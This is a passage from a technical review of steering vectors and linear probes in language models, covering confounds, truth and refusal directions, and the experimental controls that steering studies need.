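| Deception, β = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Length, β = (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.24 |

Adding δ closes the whole gap in both cases, so its success doesn't show whether the model uses deception or length. In the experiment, δ came from different statements from those tested, so the large effects were not guaranteed. They show that the city statements and the translations share something, possibly truth, that influences the verdict.

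### Steering the confound

The last two rows of the first table report a direct test of this. The likely-text vector comes from data without truth labels. In the 70-billion-parameter model, its δ closed 0.68 of the gap from false to true, more than the δ from cities (0.58) and about as much as the two from number comparisons. From true to false, it closed only 0.27 of the gap, compared with at least 0.89 for the truth vectors.

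Marks and Tegmark call the likely-text vector a surprisingly good baseline and suggest that it works because truth and probability are strongly correlated on these translations. They leave open why the vector steers the model so well even though its probe classifies statements poorly. A harder test would use the negated translations, where the correlation is reversed.

Accuracy and steering results also diverged for number comparisons. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish translations, but in the smaller model the false-to-true effect of δ fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

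### Comparisons at equal length

Later work removed the difference in scale. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) gave every vector a length of 1 and compared them for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured a concept by the total probability of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" for refusal. For a small push v, the change in this probability is approximately

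σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

Here r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest, and Jv is the change in each token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

The difference of means had 26% more capacity than fitted linear probes and 90% more than random directions. This supports the claim that δ moves outputs more, but capacity measures movement whether or not it favours the concept. Alignment varied with context, and the same vector could promote its concept in one text and suppress it in another.

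The models' sensitivity to pushes was concentrated in a few directions, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47 out of thousands. When Shafran and Geva fitted linear probes using only these directions, median steering performance improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while concept detection fell by only 3%.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad obtained the opposite ranking for truth. They shifted the activation just before the end of a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct ending compared with a random ending of the same length. Across 16 models and three datasets, the standardised effect was 0.155 for the difference of means, the weakest of four methods. It was 0.411 for the two-direction method from *Truth is Universal* and 0.439 for their own probe, which learns from every token.

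Their random ending is a good control, because a push that raises or lowers the likelihood of all endings alike cancels out. But the measure takes the absolute value of the effect, so a vector that consistently made wrong endings more likely would score as well as one that did the same for right endings. The result shows that δ isn't always the most effective vector for truth, but it doesn't reverse the earlier comparison, because they didn't test logistic regression.

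### Detection without control

Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The difference of means, δ, separated the two classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding δ should have made the model decline more questions, but the model declined fewer and made up more answers.

They compared δ with a refusal direction taken from the model's output weights. This direction is the average of the weights for tokens that often open a refusal, minus the average for tokens that open a compliant answer. Its cosine with δ was −0.06, close to the magnitude of about 0.02 expected for unrelated vectors with this many dimensions.

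This doesn't contradict the maximin theorem. If the model's refusal score follows that direction, a negative cosine means that the score is slightly lower on average for invented things than for real ones. The score then can't predict "invented" better than a constant can, so the theorem's assumption fails. The labels only record whether a question is about something invented, and the researchers wanted to change how the model answers it.

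Ablation had little effect either. When Galeone and colleagues removed a detection direction from the activations, the model's next-token prediction for the Norlandia question hardly changed. But they had found two detection directions that each separated the classes almost perfectly, with a cosine of only 0.11 between them. If many directions contain the same information, the model may still be able to use the others after one is removed, so an ablation that has little effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the property.

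The study examined one behaviour in depth, mostly in a small model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a related failure in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe could partly distinguish mistakes on medical questions that the model usually answers correctly from other mistakes (AUROC 0.67). None of 29 steering configurations reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions, and the probe's score for a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it.

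Although steering failed, erasing the mean difference with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model apparently depends on something along this direction, but Liu found that the direction mostly coincides with the general difference between right and wrong answers. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model represents this particular kind of mistake. The modest AUROC also makes the steering failure less surprising than in the Gemma experiment.

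*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) links steering failures to the output weights. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could decode all five kinds of fact tested, but steering with the difference of means had no effect because the direction wasn't aligned with those weights.

Steering can also work when the task cannot be decoded. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation. Some of these vectors steered the model with over 90% accuracy, although projecting them onto the vocabulary gave no coherent set of words. In five of the ten such cases the study examined further, even a small neural network could not decode the task.

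### Why the same vector helps some prompts and harms others

Steering can work on average and still push many prompts in the wrong direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with differences of means from contrast pairs, using 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Two measurements on the activations predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably.

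Braun relates the reliability of steering to how closely the differences within individual pairs agree in direction and how well the two classes separate along δ. If the differences point in many directions, their average describes few of them. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Both measurements help predict whether δ will steer the model, but not which property it will change. A confound that differs in the same way in every pair also produces consistent differences and well-separated classes.

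Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt for each behaviour. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. Steering successfully with one of them is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

### Different interventions give different answers

Li and colleagues' eleven-part contract requires three intervention methods to agree before anyone claims a mechanism. The methods are:

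- steering along a logistic-regression vector;
- attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt;
- one-dimensional distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping the activation's component along it between two prompts changes the output as intended.

Li and colleagues measured the size of each method's effect on every prompt and required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair of methods. None of the four model families met this threshold. Correlations between steering and DAS ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, but those between attribution patching and the other two methods ranged only from −0.20 to 0.05. Steering and DAS are closely related, so their partial agreement provides limited support.

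The direction may still have an effect, and the disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong. Attribution patching relies on a linear approximation that may be poor for large changes. Li and colleagues note that they did not calibrate the 0.6 threshold, so nobody knows how often three sound methods would pass it. Still, a researcher who ran only one of the methods would not have known that another ranked the prompts differently.

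In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) questioned what even a very successful edit can establish. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. Following an earlier study, they chose the 16 heads where probes best separated true from false answers, and added the difference of means at those heads. This worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads, a result that would normally count as good evidence that the chosen heads represent truth.

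They then replaced the difference of means with an edit trained to favour truthful answers, restricted to the same heads. This edit did almost as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but trained edits at the random heads often did just as well. Of the 24 heads they tried one at a time, five were each enough alone, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

A trained edit is much more flexible than adding δ, and many parts of a network can influence its output if training can use them. The experiment therefore shows that an edit can produce truthful answers from places with no special connection to truth, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model represents truth. It doesn't show that the 16 heads lack information about truth. The first comparison with random heads was misleading because its edit was far from optimal for those heads.

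### Controls for steering experiments

A steering experiment needs, at minimum, a comparison with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. When Galeone and colleagues tested a vector that stops Gemma from wrapping JSON in code fences, they used 100 random vectors and ten more built from irrelevant pairs of tokens. The steering vector removed the fences from every reply, and none of the controls removed any. This rules out the possibility that any vector of that length would have the same effect.

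Outperforming random directions is weak evidence that the model uses the probe's direction, because random directions are almost perpendicular to whatever direction the model does use. With 4,096 entries, a vector 84 degrees from that direction is also nearly perpendicular to it, yet would move the score about six times as far as a typical random vector.

A direction built from the confound alone is more informative. In the deception example, a researcher could subtract the average activation of short honest replies from that of long honest replies, which gives the length vector (0, 3). Scaling it to match the length component of δ gives (0, 1.5). Adding this scaled vector has the same effect as adding δ if the model uses only length, and no effect if the model uses only deception.

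The researcher can also remove the length component from δ and steer with what remains. In Xenos and colleagues' experiment with skewed topics, removing the topic component improved steering. If a vector stops working after the removal, its original effect probably came from the confound, unless the removal also deleted part of the concept.

When steering fails, the researcher needs to check that the same code works in another case. Liu steered refusal as this check and found a significant effect, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the 29 null results.

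Checks on unrelated abilities show whether an intervention is specific, since removing a direction could reduce harmful replies simply by making the model worse at everything. When Li and colleagues ablated their direction in Llama, accuracy on general knowledge went from 0.610 to 0.614 and on school mathematics from 0.76 to 0.81, while a coding score fell from 0.988 to 0.975. All three scores were within the limits set in advance. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 8.8%, a side effect that an accuracy test would not detect. Qwen3 failed the check because its mathematics score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. Li and colleagues did not test the other two model families.
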